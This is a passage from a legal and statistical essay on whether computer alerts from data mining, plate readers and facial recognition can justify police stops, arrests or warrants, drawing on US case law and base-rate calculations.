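But the simulation assumed that first-round mistakes were unrelated to who knew whom. Jensen and colleagues called this "almost certainly false" in many real cases. Members of a family, a mosque or an aid charity may share a trait that the first test wrongly counts as a sign of guilt. They would then all have high scores and be linked to one another, so averaging would reinforce the mistakes. The simulation's base rate, 2 per cent, was also 2,000 times the rate in Taipale's example. The base rate doesn't affect the improvement in sorting,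 but it does affect the share of alerts that are right.

Critics of data mining made the opposite mistake about overlap. In January 2003 the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, warned Congress that a 99.9 per cent accurate system that screened the whole country every month could wrongly identify as many as three million citizens a year. Jensen and colleagues objected that this figure assumes the errors fall on different people each month. If the errors overlap, the program flags mostly the same 300,000 people every time. Fewer innocent people then come under suspicion, but those who do may never be cleared, which is arguably a stronger reason to have someone check the results.

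### Objections to multi-stage screening

The reply to Jonas and Harper rested largely on Ted Senator's *Multi-Stage Classification* (2005), which studied how to build a screening process from a series of increasingly accurate and expensive tests. In *On the Efficacy of Data Mining for Security Applications* (2009), Senator examined nine common criticisms of such systems. His answer to the criticism about false positives starts from a high-risk group that contains 5 per cent of the population and is ten times more likely to include terrorists. He then applies two independent tests, one 99 per cent accurate and the other 99.9 per cent. Senator says this would detect almost all terrorist groups of a reasonable size.

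The tests work better against groups than against people acting alone. If "ten times" means ten times the average rate, the high-risk group contains only 1,500 of Taipale's 3,000 terrorists, and the other half are never tested. A cell of five would still have about a 97 per cent chance of having at least one member in the high-risk group, if each member's chance was independent, and investigators could find the others through that member. Someone acting alone would have a 50 per cent chance of never being tested. Senator called the lone attacker the most serious of the nine criticisms and suggested other defences, such as tighter control of dangerous materials. Jensen and colleagues also said that their method offered almost no advantage against people who have no contact with other terrorists.

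Another of the nine was that terrorists could learn to evade the system. A group could send its members on harmless practice flights, see who never gets extra screening, and give that person the bomb. Senator replied that this takes many recruits and that each practice flight risks exposing the group. An automatic consequence would probably make such testing easier, because a recruit whom the airline turns away at the gate knows at once that the system flagged him, whereas he learns nothing if the alert only leads an analyst to open a file.

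Senator also agreed that predictive data mining was unlikely to be useful as the first step in mass screening, for the reasons Jonas and Harper gave, but said that they were really arguing against one design. He wrote that agencies rarely if ever relied on a pattern match for "any consequential action" and should not. The critics and the defenders of data mining therefore both rejected an automatic trigger. They disagreed about whether the first search was worth running, which depends on error rates that neither side had measured in a working counterterrorism system.

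### How sure should police be before they act?

Harper told the hearing that whether data mining "works" depends on what a match leads to. A shop that posts flyers to the wrong people 95 per cent of the time loses perhaps 50 cents on each. A card company that suspects fraud can call the customer. Pulling travellers out of line or tapping their phones requires much greater accuracy.

A short calculation makes this more precise. Let p be the probability that the flagged person is guilty, H the harm of acting against an innocent person, and B the harm prevented by acting against a guilty one. On average, acting prevents p × B of harm and causes (1 − p) × H. It is worth acting only if the first is larger than the second, which rearranges to:

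p > H ÷ (H + B)

If a mistake would do as much harm as acting against a guilty person could prevent, police should act only when guilt is more likely than not. If a mistake would do very little harm by comparison, a small probability of guilt is enough.

The table below applies this to three actions. The harm figures are invented. One unit is the harm done when an analyst looks at an innocent person's records, and each action is assumed to prevent 1,000 units if the person is guilty. The three probabilities come from the screening example: 1 per cent after a single alert, 9 per cent after alerts from two tests that share a tenth of their false alerts, and 91 per cent after alerts from two independent tests.

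| Action | H | Cut-off | At 1% | At 9% | At 91% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer look at records | 1 | 0.1% | Act | Act | Act |
| Roadside stop | 50 | 4.8% | Don't act | Act | Act |
| Arrest | 2,000 | 67% | Don't act | Don't act | Act |

The same alert can therefore justify opening a file without justifying a stop, and can justify a stop without justifying an arrest.

B should be the extra harm police prevent by arresting someone now instead of investigating first. A terrorist attack does far more than 1,000 units of harm, but setting B to the full harm compares an arrest with doing nothing. If that harm is a million units, the cut-off for an arrest falls to 0.2 per cent, and police using the formula would arrest all 302,994 people on the first alert. Suppose instead that an investigation takes a day and one terrorist in a thousand would strike during that day. Arresting a terrorist immediately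 then prevents 1,000 units of harm on average, and the cut-off is 67 per cent. If half of them would strike that day, the cut-off is 0.4 per cent, and an arrest on a 1 per cent alert makes sense. The case for investigating first is therefore weaker the more likely an attack is before the investigation ends.

As an example of a low cut-off, Taipale cited a 1971 ruling in which a federal court approved a behaviour profile for picking out possible hijackers, although only 6 per cent of the passengers searched because of it were armed. By the formula, those searches were worthwhile if finding an armed passenger prevented at least sixteen times as much harm as a pointless search caused. Most people would probably accept a 6 per cent success rate for a pat-down before a flight, but few would accept it for a night in jail.

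The formula adds up harm without regard to who suffers it, so it can't be used to settle Senator's question of whether it is better "to inconvenience one person a lot or many people a little". Jensen and colleagues noted that reasonable people disagree about how bad each kind of error is. The formula also needs a true probability, and most data mining programs produce only a score. A score of 0.9 can't be read as a 90 per cent chance of guilt unless someone has checked that about 90 per cent of people with that score turned out to be guilty.

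### Error rates in use

The Association for Computing Machinery thought in 2003 that 99.9 per cent accuracy was unachievable. On a narrower task, police cameras now seem to do much better. According to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026), London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces with live facial recognition and had one false match. That error rate is one five-hundredth of the rate in Taipale's example. With the same detection rate as in that example, a search of 300 million people for 3,000 targets would then produce about 600 false alerts, and 83 per cent of all alerts would be right.

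There are two reasons for caution. One false match is too few to establish a rate, since a system with five times that error rate would still have a 4 per cent chance of producing one or none in a trial of that size. Matching faces is also much easier than predicting crime. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition* page explains that the cameras help officers find people on a watchlist, so the software has a picture of each person it is looking for, whereas nobody knows what a future terrorist's bank records look like.

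The rail trial also shows that a low error rate doesn't make a search useful. It cost £320,000 and led directly to no arrests. A six-month Metropolitan Police pilot in Croydon, south London, covered a crowd of similar size and did lead to arrests. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) gives the force's own count of 173 arrests from more than 470,000 people passing the cameras, or about one for every 2,700. More wanted people may have walked past in Croydon, or the watchlists or the number of officers nearby may have differed.

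Neither pair of figures gives the share of alerts that were correct, which is the number that matters most for an automatic trigger. Calculating that share requires the total number of alerts and the number that identified the right person. An arrest total leaves out people whom officers stopped by mistake and let go, and a rate per face scanned looks tiny because almost no one who walks past is flagged.

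Volume matters as much for licence plate readers. If one in a thousand of the Westchester network's 16.2 million weekly readings set off a false alert, police would receive 16,200 false alerts a week. At the rail trial's rate, they would receive about 32, few enough for an officer to check each one. Testing how well the cameras read plates would not reveal errors caused by out-of-date hot lists.

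With other systems, it can be hard to tell whether an alert was an error. If a gunshot detector sends officers to a street where they find no casings or witnesses, the sound may have been a firework, or someone may have fired a gun and driven off. The reported error rate will be too high if an auditor counts every unconfirmed alert as false, and too low if a company counts only proven mistakes. A pattern search for drug couriers has the same problem, since officers who find nothing in a car may have stopped an innocent driver or a courier who had already made the delivery.

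Agencies could still learn a good deal by checking a sample of the people they flag, as the National Research Council recommended. Its 2008 report, *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists*, found "little evidence of any effective evaluation" of the counterterrorism programs then in use. Finding out how many guilty people a system misses is harder, because someone has to examine people it did not flag. Airport inspectors can open some unflagged bags at random, but doing the same on a highway would mean searching the cars of drivers whom nobody suspects.

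## Can a computer's output alone justify a stop or an arrest in US law?

The Supreme Court has never decided whether an alert from a pattern-based search is enough for a stop. Both sides base their arguments on its decisions about wanted flyers, drug-courier profiles, anonymous tips, trained dogs and car registration records. Those decisions suggest that an alert without other evidence will usually not amount to reasonable suspicion, but that an officer may not need much more.

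### A wanted flyer with no officer behind it

In *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* (2016), the law professor Michael Rich made the most direct argument that an alert is not enough. He started from a rule that lets police officers rely on one another. In United States v. Hensley (1985), police in an Ohio suburb had put out a flyer saying they wanted Thomas Hensley in connection with a robbery. Officers in Kentucky stopped his car because of the flyer, without knowing the evidence behind it. The Supreme Court upheld the stop, on the principle that an officer may act on a colleague's request if the colleague had reasonable suspicion. In Whiteley v. Warden (1971), the Court had thrown out an arrest because the sheriff behind a radio bulletin had too little evidence. Under this rule, someone involved must have grounds for the stop or arrest, but it need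 not be the officer who carries it out.

A police department could argue that an alert is an electronic flyer and that an officer may act on it in the same way. Rich replies that an algorithm is not a colleague in the sense that Hensley requires. Before a stop or an arrest, police establish the facts, such as where a man stood and whom he met, and someone then decides whether those facts amount to reasonable suspicion or probable cause. A plate reader helps only with the facts, while a program that predicts who is committing a crime also takes over the decision.

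Courts expect the decision to stop or arrest someone to take account of all the circumstances, including those that point to innocence, but an algorithm can consider only its own data. Rich gives the example of an algorithm that flags a man as a probable drug seller when he is actually handing out church flyers. If the program has data only on where he stands and how many people stop beside him, the two activities may look identical, whereas an officer on the pavement can see the difference at once. Rich concluded that the prediction can be one of the circumstances, but a person has to weigh it with the others.

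The example is persuasive, but it doesn't fully distinguish algorithms from human colleagues. The Ohio police who issued the flyer could not see what Hensley was doing when the Kentucky officers found him. No officer knows all the circumstances, and courts ask only what the facts known to the police would suggest to a reasonable person. If a human colleague had radioed in the tip about the man on the corner, the officer who arrived would still have had to take notice of the church flyers. So the example mainly supports requiring the officer who acts to consider what is visible at the scene, whether the request came from a person or a computer.

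Rich also conceded that an officer's check may make the results less accurate. Suppose an algorithm flags 100 people, 80 of whom are guilty. An officer then reviews each case, correctly clears 10 of the 20 innocent people and mistakenly clears 20 of the 80 guilty ones.

| | Police stop everyone flagged | An officer checks first |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people stopped | 80 | 60 |
| Innocent people stopped | 20 | 10 |
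| Correct decisions out of 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Share of stops that are right | 80% | 86% |

The officer has made more wrong decisions than the algorithm would have, but has stopped half as many innocent people. A police chief would care about the 20 guilty people who got away. They matter less under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unjustified intrusions. Brennan-Marquez (2017) observed in *Plausible Cause* that a guilty person whom the police overlook has suffered no intrusion. Rich's concession is therefore less damaging in law than it first appears, unless the officer clears mostly guilty people.

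### Should accuracy be enough?

Taipale took nearly the opposite view in 2007, arguing that courts should consider only how strongly a match points to crime. He called automated pattern analysis "the electronic equivalent of observing suspicious behavior". He also quoted the Supreme Court's remark that reasonable suspicion deals with probabilities, not certainties.

That remark comes from United States v. Cortez (1981), where the Supreme Court said that the facts must also raise a suspicion about the particular person whom police stop. Taipale answered that the Fourth Amendment does not require individualised suspicion for every search. Officers don't need it for airport screening or sobriety checkpoints, where they check everyone or follow a fixed rule, but they do need it for an ordinary roadside stop, which is where most of the present disputes arise.

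Taipale's main precedent was United States v. Lopez (1971), the hijacker-profile case in which 6 per cent of the passengers searched were armed. He quoted Judge Jack Weinstein's comment that the profiling system in effect "acts as informer". But marshals frisked a passenger who matched the profile only after he had also set off a metal detector and failed to produce satisfactory identification. Weinstein was willing to accept the system only while it remained objective and neutral, and he suppressed the evidence against Lopez because airline staff had changed the profile and added an ethnic criterion.

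Lopez therefore supports Taipale's view that a profile can contribute to suspicion, and it fits his rule that a match should lead to more investigation. It gives less support to the idea that accuracy is all that matters. Taipale said that race cannot be the sole basis for suspicion because it does not reliably predict crime. But most people would object to stopping drivers for their race even if race did reliably predict crime.

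Berman (2020) argued in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data* that accuracy is necessary but never sufficient. In her opening example, an officer stops a car for rolling through a red light and runs the plate. A computer model that is right 80 per cent of the time predicts that the car is carrying drugs. Lawyers generally agree that probable cause can exist when the chance is below 50 per cent, so if probability were the whole test, the officer could open the trunk.

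Berman compares this with a reliable study that finds drugs in 60 per cent of the dormitory rooms at Harvard. A judge would not let police search a room on the basis of the study alone, since it gives no reason to choose that room rather than the one next door. Marijuana smoke coming from under a particular door would give them a reason. If police then found no drugs, something unusual would have to explain the smoke, whereas finding none in a room picked because of the study would need no explanation, since four in ten rooms have none. In Berman's view, requiring individualised suspicion protects people's dignity, their autonomy and their right to a fair procedure, and police who rely on a bare statistic do not respect any of these.

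An alert about a car is a harder case than the dormitory, because it distinguishes one car from another. The Westchester search gave police a reason to look at David Zayas that did not apply to most of the other drivers in the database. Berman's stronger point is that if the model flags a car wrongly, the police can say only that it was one of the 20 in 100 alerts that are wrong, unless they know which facts led to the alert. She allows that some statistical evidence, such as DNA from a crime scene, may be strong enough to overcome this problem, because the presence of an innocent person's DNA there would need explaining.

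She also relies on an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman to show that people reason through stories. They told participants that 85 per cent of a city's taxis were green and 15 per cent blue, and that a witness to a hit-and-run, who identified colours correctly 80 per cent of the time, had said the taxi was blue. If green and blue taxis had accidents in proportion to their numbers, then in 100 such accidents the witness would correctly report a blue taxi 12 times and mistake a green one for blue 17 times. The chance that the taxi was blue is 12 in 29, or 41 per cent, but participants put it at 80 per cent. They came much closer to the right answer when told instead that green taxis caused 85 per cent of the accidents, perhaps because bad driving by green-taxi drivers gave them a story to reason from.

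Berman is probably right that courts work this way, but the experiment is a poor reason to want them to. The people who followed the witness's story gave an estimate nearly double the true probability. A police officer who reasoned as they did would stop the wrong taxi more often than the right one, and could still explain the stops convincingly.

### What would count as an explanation?

Brennan-Marquez accepts police use of predictions if officers can explain them. He imagines a Contraband Detector that uses more than 100 variables to find homes with illegal weapons. It is right about 80 per cent of the time, but it displays only an address, and the officers cannot tell which variables mattered. He argues that this is not probable cause, because police must be able to say why the facts suggest a crime, and a judge must be able to compare their account with the best innocent explanation.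 A tool's output can be one of those facts if a person can follow how the tool reached it.

He doesn't think it is enough to know what triggered the alert, either. Suppose 80 per cent of homes using ten times the average amount of electricity have turned out to be drug factories. Although the theory is easy to understand, the electricity bill alone doesn't show whether a given home contains grow lights or, say, a pottery kiln.

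Selbst (2017), in *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords*, accepted that probable cause involves explanations but thought the Contraband Detector was an impossible machine. A court can question the designers of a real system about their assumptions and data. Testers can also change one input at a time and see how the output changes, even if nobody can describe the whole model. Selbst also had a good answer to the electricity example. If a model has information that separates kilns from drug factories, its probability will already reflect that information, so a figure of 80 per cent already takes the innocent explanations into account.

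They have had it only if the relevant facts were in the data, as Selbst recognised. This suggests a practical reason for wanting an explanation, apart from what a judge may need. An explanation helps officers find errors that accuracy testing can only count. An officer told that a house uses ten times the normal electricity can find out whether the owner sells pots, but one told only "80 per cent" doesn't know what to check. A deputy who knows that a car is under suspicion for a three-hour round trip can look for an ordinary reason to make that trip.

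Berman wants a reason for acting against this particular person that would leave something to explain if it proved wrong. Testing a model and listing its variables don't provide such a reason, but they do bring an unexplained score closer to evidence that a court can examine. Selbst himself wanted police to test predictive models and disclose their training data and assumptions before adopting them.

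### When the data supports what an officer sees

Most alerts will reach court alongside other evidence, so the weight a judge gives an alert will matter more often than whether it would be enough alone. Ferguson (2012), in *Predictive Policing and Reasonable Suspicion*, expected crime forecasts to significantly affect how courts assess stops. Arcila (2014) agreed but found that outcome "sufficiently perilous" to oppose.

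Ferguson (2015), in *Big Data and Predictive Reasonable Suspicion*, used Terry v. Ohio, the 1968 case that allowed brief stops on reasonable suspicion, to show how data can affect such suspicion. In the real case, McFadden, a Cleveland detective, watched John Terry and two other men pace outside a shop and look in its window, and suspected that they were planning a robbery. In Ferguson's version, McFadden identifies Terry by facial recognition and learns from police databases that he has convictions, is addicted to drugs and associates with a violent gangster. None of this shows that Terry is about to commit a crime, but combined with the pacing, it makes reasonable suspicion easier to find, and Ferguson thinks it probably makes the finding more reliable too.

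Ferguson goes further, suggesting that some records might be enough for a stop, such as a long history of robbing shops or plate-reader data that placed the suspect near earlier robberies. Commercial data can also change the meaning of what an officer sees. Debt, though no sign of crime in itself, might count against a man behaving oddly outside a jeweller's. His recent purchase of a ski mask could add enough suspicion to justify stopping him.

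The facts in these examples are an improvement over a detective's hunch, because they are specific to Terry and a lawyer can check them. But police can now find facts like these about almost anyone. The Terry standard restrained officers partly because they usually knew nothing about a stranger except what the stranger did in front of them. Ferguson concluded that reasonable suspicion could turn from a protection against unreasonable stops into "a means of justifying those same stops". Berman makes a similar point by listing small offences, such as jumping a subway turnstile, that most people have committed at some time. If police can search every record first and look for a reason afterwards, requiring *some* specific fact restrains them very little.

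When Joh (2015) reviewed the work of Ferguson and Rich in *What Big Data Means for the Fourth Amendment*, programs that alerted police to suspicious people were not yet part of ordinary policing, but Ferguson and Rich both expected them to be soon. The border is one of the few places where such alerts need less legal support, because officers there may carry out routine searches without suspicion. *Reasonably Suspicious Algorithms* argues for using predictive policing at the border, but only with rigorous safeguards. Border Patrol agents who stop cars on ordinary roads away from the border need reasonable suspicion, like other police.

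### Profiles, informants and drug dogs

Courts already have rules for three sources of suspicion that resemble an algorithm, and each rule would treat an alert differently.

A drug-courier profile is a list of traits that agents associate with smugglers. Taipale counted at least six cases in which the Supreme Court upheld stops where agents used one. In the best known, United States v. Sokolow (1989), a man had paid $2,100 in cash for air tickets, travelled under a name that did not match his telephone number, and flown from Honolulu to Miami for only two days. The Court said that agents must state the facts that made them suspicious, and that appearing in a profile does not reduce the value of those facts, though it does not add to it either. In Reid v. Georgia (1980), the Court rejected a stop because most of the facts that matched the profile, such as arriving early in the morning from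 Fort Lauderdale without checked luggage, described a great many innocent travellers.

If courts treated an alert as a profile, the police in the Zayas case would have had to argue that the two trips themselves were suspicious, rather than rely on the software having picked out the car. An alert from a model with 100 variables would be harder to defend, because nobody could list the facts in a way that a judge could weigh. Yet this test is not always demanding, and police with an alert could probably find some fact to cite. Dissenting in Sokolow, Justice Thurgood Marshall pointed out that courts had variously counted getting off a plane first, last or in the middle as suspicious.

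The rules for informants put more weight on the source. Since Illinois v. Gates (1983), judges have considered an informant's record, how the informant knows the facts, and whether police have confirmed any of them. An algorithm can do well on its record, since an agency could count how many of its last thousand alerts were right. It usually does badly on how it knows the facts, because it matches patterns and hasn't witnessed a crime, unlike an informant who saw a gun.

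Under Florida v. J.L. (2000), confirming a suspect's description is not enough to justify a search based on an anonymous tip. A caller said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop was carrying a gun. Police found him there, searched him and found a gun. The Court unanimously ruled the search unlawful because the matching shirt showed only that the caller had described the right person, not that the caller knew about a crime. By the same reasoning, an officer who confirms that a flagged car is a grey Chevrolet with the right plate has not confirmed any link to drugs.

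Cases on drug dogs offer the best support for treating an alert as enough. In Florida v. Harris (2013), a dog reacted to the door handle of a truck, and the officer found ingredients for making methamphetamine inside. Florida's highest court had required records of how often the dog was wrong in the field, but the US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that if a genuine organisation has certified a dog after testing it in controlled conditions, a court may presume that its alert supplies probable cause for a search, although the defendant can challenge the training or the way the handler behaved. The dog, like Brennan-Marquez's detector, is a black box whose test results are enough without an explanation of how it detects drugs.

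Two differences weigh against extending this to pattern-based searches. Dog trainers hide drugs in some containers and not others, so they know whether each alert is correct. Nobody has a comparable set of drivers whose guilt or innocence is certain for testing a model that predicts drug runs, and past arrests leave out the couriers whom police never caught. A dog also responds to a smell that is present at the time, which is much more direct evidence of a crime than a past journey.

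The reliability of an alert also depends on which cars are checked. Suppose a dog alerts to 95 per cent of cars with drugs and 5 per cent of those without. If a handler brings it only to cars that have an even chance of containing drugs, 95 per cent of its alerts will be right. If it checks every car on a motorway and one in 100 has drugs, only 16 per cent will be right. Handlers usually bring a dog to a car that an officer has already stopped, although sometimes only for a traffic offence. A plate-reader search starts with everybody, so with the same test score its alerts would be right much less often.

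### What courts have held about databases and cameras

The clearest ruling on an unconfirmed alert is Green v. City and County of San Francisco (2014). A police camera misread one digit of Denise Green's plate and matched her Lexus to a stolen GMC truck. The officers in the camera car could not read the plate in the blurred photograph and radioed ahead. A sergeant pulled in behind Green but did not check the plate before stopping her. Officers pointed guns at her and handcuffed her. In the federal appeals court, both sides agreed that an unconfirmed plate-reader hit was not by itself reasonable suspicion. The court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether the sergeant could reasonably assume that his colleagues had confirmed the match.

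That last point applies Hensley's rule to an alert. Each officer could think that another had checked it, but nobody had. The check would also have been very easy, since the plate was in front of the sergeant and the wanted vehicle was a truck. Green therefore offers little guidance on what police must do when they cannot quickly confirm an alert, such as one based on a pattern of journeys.

Kansas v. Glover (2020) is more favourable to police. A deputy ran a pickup truck's plate and learned that its owner, Glover, had lost his licence. He assumed that Glover was driving and stopped the truck without checking. The Supreme Court upheld the stop 8–1 because it was common sense that owners often drive their own cars, and the deputy knew of nothing to suggest otherwise. If he had seen a woman in her twenties at the wheel when the records described a man in his sixties, he would have lost that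 justification.

The database entry and one ordinary inference were enough in Glover, so an officer doesn't always have to investigate before a stop. The decision also separates two readings of Rich's church-flyer example. An officer who noticed the flyers would have to take them into account, but the decision does not require the officer to go close enough to notice them. The majority still required individualised suspicion and said that a demographic profile would not be enough. The database entry also established directly that Glover was breaking the law if he was driving, which a pattern of legal journeys cannot do.

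The meaning of a database result depends on how the database works. In United States v. Esquivel-Rios (2013), a Kansas trooper asked about a temporary Colorado licence plate. The dispatcher found no record of it, but added that Colorado's temporary plates usually did not show up. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals court judge, began the opinion with "garbage in, garbage out" and sent the case back. His reason was an example of the base-rate problem, since a missing record is no evidence of a fake plate if genuine plates are missing too.

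Gunshot detectors identify where shots were fired but not who fired them. In United States v. Rickmon (2020), a federal appeals court upheld the stop of a car leaving a street in Peoria, Illinois, where sensors had reported shots. The officer had also heard of emergency calls, arrived within minutes, and saw no other car on the road. The majority doubted that a single alert would have been enough to justify the stop. In a case like this, most of the suspicion of the driver comes from what the officer saw.

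An arrest that follows a facial recognition match usually depends on some additional evidence, but that evidence may not be independent of the match. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Software had suggested her as a match, and the victim then chose her photograph from a line-up. In August 2025 a federal judge ruled against Woodruff in her lawsuit over the arrest. Software that searches for similar faces will tend to find someone whom a witness could also mistake for the criminal, so the witness's identification may repeat the software's error instead of corroborating the match.

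Juries, including one in Texas, have also begun to hear disputes over pattern alerts, but police can often avoid the legal question by stopping the car for a traffic violation. Even a driver who proves that the alert was wrong may not be able to keep the resulting evidence out of court. In Herring v. United States (2009), police in Alabama arrested Bennie Herring because a neighbouring county's computer listed a warrant for him, and they found drugs and a gun. Within minutes, a clerk rang back to say that the warrant had been withdrawn months before. The Supreme Court assumed that the arrest was unlawful but ruled, by five votes to four, that prosecutors could use the evidence because the mistake was isolated carelessness. It said that it might decide differently if police had kept their records recklessly. To show recklessness, a defendant would need to know how often a system makes mistakes,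 which agencies seldom measure.

### If the machine can investigate

Rich wrote about algorithms that classified people from a fixed set of data. By late 2026, AI systems could also look for further evidence on their own. Suppose such a system flagged the man on the corner, then used a street camera to read his flyers and found the church's notice of the event. It would then have evidence of the circumstance that Rich's algorithm missed, and could withdraw the alert before any officer left the station.

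For cases like this, the limits of a program's data are no longer a good reason to require a person. An officer's information is limited too, and the system may have searched more thoroughly. Brennan-Marquez anticipated this problem in 2017. He called the argument that machines are not yet intelligent enough to replace judges "weak" and limited in time, and preferred to base his case on the need to balance values that may conflict.

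Other parts of Rich's argument are stronger. Some facts are available only at the scene or from the suspect, like the whiskey museum pamphlet that reassured Grace Knowles's officer. A system that collects more evidence may take it from the same mistaken file. Searching further helps police only if the system looks as hard for innocent explanations as for guilty ones. If it keeps searching until it finds something suspicious, it will eventually succeed with nearly everyone, which is a stronger form of Berman's worry. A court would need to know what the system searched for and what it found in the person's favour.

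A system could record all of that, and might report that the man on the corner had met fourteen people, taken money from nine of them and handed each of the nine a small bag from behind a drainpipe, with the video attached. An officer who watched the video would have reasonable suspicion under the ordinary rules, and probably more. The grounds would be what the man did, which a judge could see on the video, and the computer's assessment of him would hardly matter. A system that reported only a score of 97 per cent after the same investigation would give the officer much less to show a court. Under Hensley, an officer who asks a colleague to make a stop must have had specific facts, and better investigative software makes it easier to insist that police produce them.

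## When should a judge have to approve the next step?

Courts usually judge police suspicion after the event, and mostly in cases where officers found something. David Zayas could challenge the search of his car because it led to a prosecution. When police stop a driver on the same kind of alert and then release them, the driver seldom goes to court, so judges rarely see the mistakes. A judge who has to approve a step in advance decides before anyone knows the result.

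The law could require a judge's approval before police search the data, before they identify the person behind a match, or before they act against that person. In Westchester County, police searched two years of license plate readings, connected a plate to its owner, and stopped the car, all without a warrant.

| Point | What a judge can check | What a judge can't yet know |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | The purpose, the records, the model and its likely errors | Whom the search will flag |
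| Before naming | Whether one record stands out enough to identify its owner | Innocent facts that depend on who the owner is |
| Before action | All the evidence about this person | Anything police leave out of the application |

### Before the search: the Pentagon committee's scheme

In its 2004 report, *Safeguarding Privacy in the Fight Against Terrorism*, the Pentagon's advisory committee set out a detailed plan for court approval at the earliest point. The committee defined data mining so broadly that it had to separate the searches that needed a court's approval from those that did not.

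| Kind of search | What the committee would have required |
|---|---|
| A search of records that identify Americans | A written finding by the agency's head, technical safeguards, a court order and audits |
| A search of records without names | The same, but with a court order only before anyone restores a name |
| A search of information that the public can get free of charge | Written authorisation and audits |
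| A search for a particular suspect, for example in a passenger list | Exempt |
| Foreign intelligence that does not involve Americans, and checks on federal employees connected with their jobs | Exempt |

The committee exempted the last two groups because other rules already governed them. Court orders would come from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and normally hears only from the government. An agency would have to give specific facts showing that the search was likely to produce information about terrorists and that anonymous data would not be enough. This wording resembles that of reasonable suspicion, but the facts would have to justify the search as a whole, not suspicion of any one person. In an emergency, the agency could search first and apply for the order afterwards.

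Two of the eight members added separate statements. William Coleman, a former transportation secretary, dissented because he thought the restrictions went further than the law required and would hinder the fight against terrorism. Floyd Abrams, a lawyer known for First Amendment cases, defended the restrictions.

Coleman's view of the law was well founded in 2004. The U.S. Supreme Court had held in the 1970s that people had no constitutional protection for the records their banks and telephone companies kept about them, so requiring a court order for such records was a policy choice. The law has since moved closer to the committee's position. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone's location history from Google, even if it covers only a short period.

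If the committee's rules had applied to county police, the Westchester query would have needed a court order, because it searched identifiable records for a pattern. The lighter rules for public information would not have covered it, because the public can't look up two years of licence plate sightings, even though anyone on the pavement can see a plate.

A judge can approve a search without asking whether it works. Solove (2008), in *Data Mining and the Security-Liberty Debate*, described the random bag searches that police began on the New York subway after the London bombings. A federal appeals court upheld them without examining the data on how many checkpoints the police ran. Solove objected that this way of weighing security against liberty would justify nearly any search, because preventing terrorism matters so much that even a tiny contribution to it seems to outweigh the loss of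 liberty.

Judge Richard Posner and others have defended this deference by arguing that judges know little about national security. Solove replied that judges can require officials to explain a security measure without having to design one themselves. For data mining, a judge could ask how many people the program flagged in a trial run and how many of those alerts were right. The history of telephone surveillance supports Solove's concern. From 2006, the surveillance court repeatedly approved the bulk collection of Americans' call records. In 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the call-records program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

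### Before naming: selective revelation

The earlier example of a chemical buyer who rents a truck shows how the selective revelation that Taipale wanted could work, here with invented numbers:

1. An analyst asks for everyone in one state who bought more than half a tonne of fertiliser and rented a truck within the same two weeks. The system replaces each name with a code and reports only that 214 codes match.
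2. The analyst excludes registered farms, which leaves nine codes. The system now shows quantities, dates and rental terms for those nine, but no names, addresses or card numbers.
3. The buyer behind code 6 visited five shops in one day and then rented a truck for a one-way trip to a city. The analyst asks a judge for that buyer's name. The application includes the query, the number of matches at each stage, and how often earlier requests of this kind led to a real threat.
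4. If the judge agrees, an official outside the analyst's team unlocks that one name, and the system records the disclosure.

The judge could also ask for another anonymous check first, such as whether code 6 had bought the same amount every spring. If so, the buyer is probably a farmer or landscaper who never registered, and the judge could refuse to release the name. Either way, the analyst never learns the other 213 names. An order to release the name would not authorise a stop or a search.

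The judge would decide without knowing the buyer's religion or ethnicity, which removes one source of bias. But leaving out the name can also hide an innocent explanation, because a local judge might recognise the name of a garden centre but would learn nothing from "code 6".

Police used a similar process to investigate the 2019 credit union robbery behind *Chatrie*. A Virginia magistrate approved a warrant that let them obtain Google's location records in steps. Google first gave them anonymous data for every phone within a 150-metre radius of the credit union, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. Officers narrowed the list and received two hours of movements for the remaining phones, including movements outside that radius. They narrowed it again, and Google gave them identifying information for three users, including Okello Chatrie.

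The magistrate signed the warrant once, at the beginning. The officers then chose, without returning to a judge, whose movements to follow in the anonymous data and, finally, whom to identify by name. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held the warrant invalid for that reason, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *Supreme Court geofence ruling expands constitutional privacy protection for electronic records*. The majority left the appeals court to decide whether there was probable cause for each step, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*.

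Jackson's approach would make selective revelation a real check, but hiding names protects people only while the remaining data doesn't identify them. Google's records located a phone to within about twenty metres, roughly every two minutes. If an anonymous phone is at a house overnight, police can look up who lives there. For data this detailed, a judge should have to approve the second step before officers receive the longer trail.

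### Before action: what the application should disclose

When police apply for a warrant to search a home or an online account, the judge can consider all the evidence about one person. If an alert is part of that evidence, the judge needs to know how often such alerts are right, what data produced this one, and what evidence suggests the person is innocent.

Child-abuse investigations provide some of the best recent examples. In these investigations, companies such as Google compare users' files with digital fingerprints of known illegal images. In one case, a trial judge called Google's matching "exceedingly reliable". Judge Thacker (2026), in *United States of America v. Nico Aaron Lowers*, rejected that finding because the government had offered no evidence for it. At the hearing, the government's lawyer cited odds of one in 9.2 quintillion but conceded that no expert in the case had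 given that figure.

Even if the figure is correct, it is only the chance that two different files happen to share a fingerprint. A company that compared a trillion uploads with ten million fingerprints would expect about one such coincidence. The figure does not include cases in which an employee wrongly labelled the original image as illegal, or in which the software also accepts images that are merely similar. Thacker cited a case in which Facebook reported a match to images that did not meet the legal definition. An application should therefore give the share of past alerts that turned out to be right, and how many were checked, rather than the theoretical accuracy of one component.

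What the judge is told matters because "match" can mean different things. Judge Pan explained in *United States of America v. Stephen Johnson* (2026) that Google's video tool flags a file if any relevant part of it matches a known video, and that it also flags slightly modified copies. A judge who read only that the files matched might assume they were identical.

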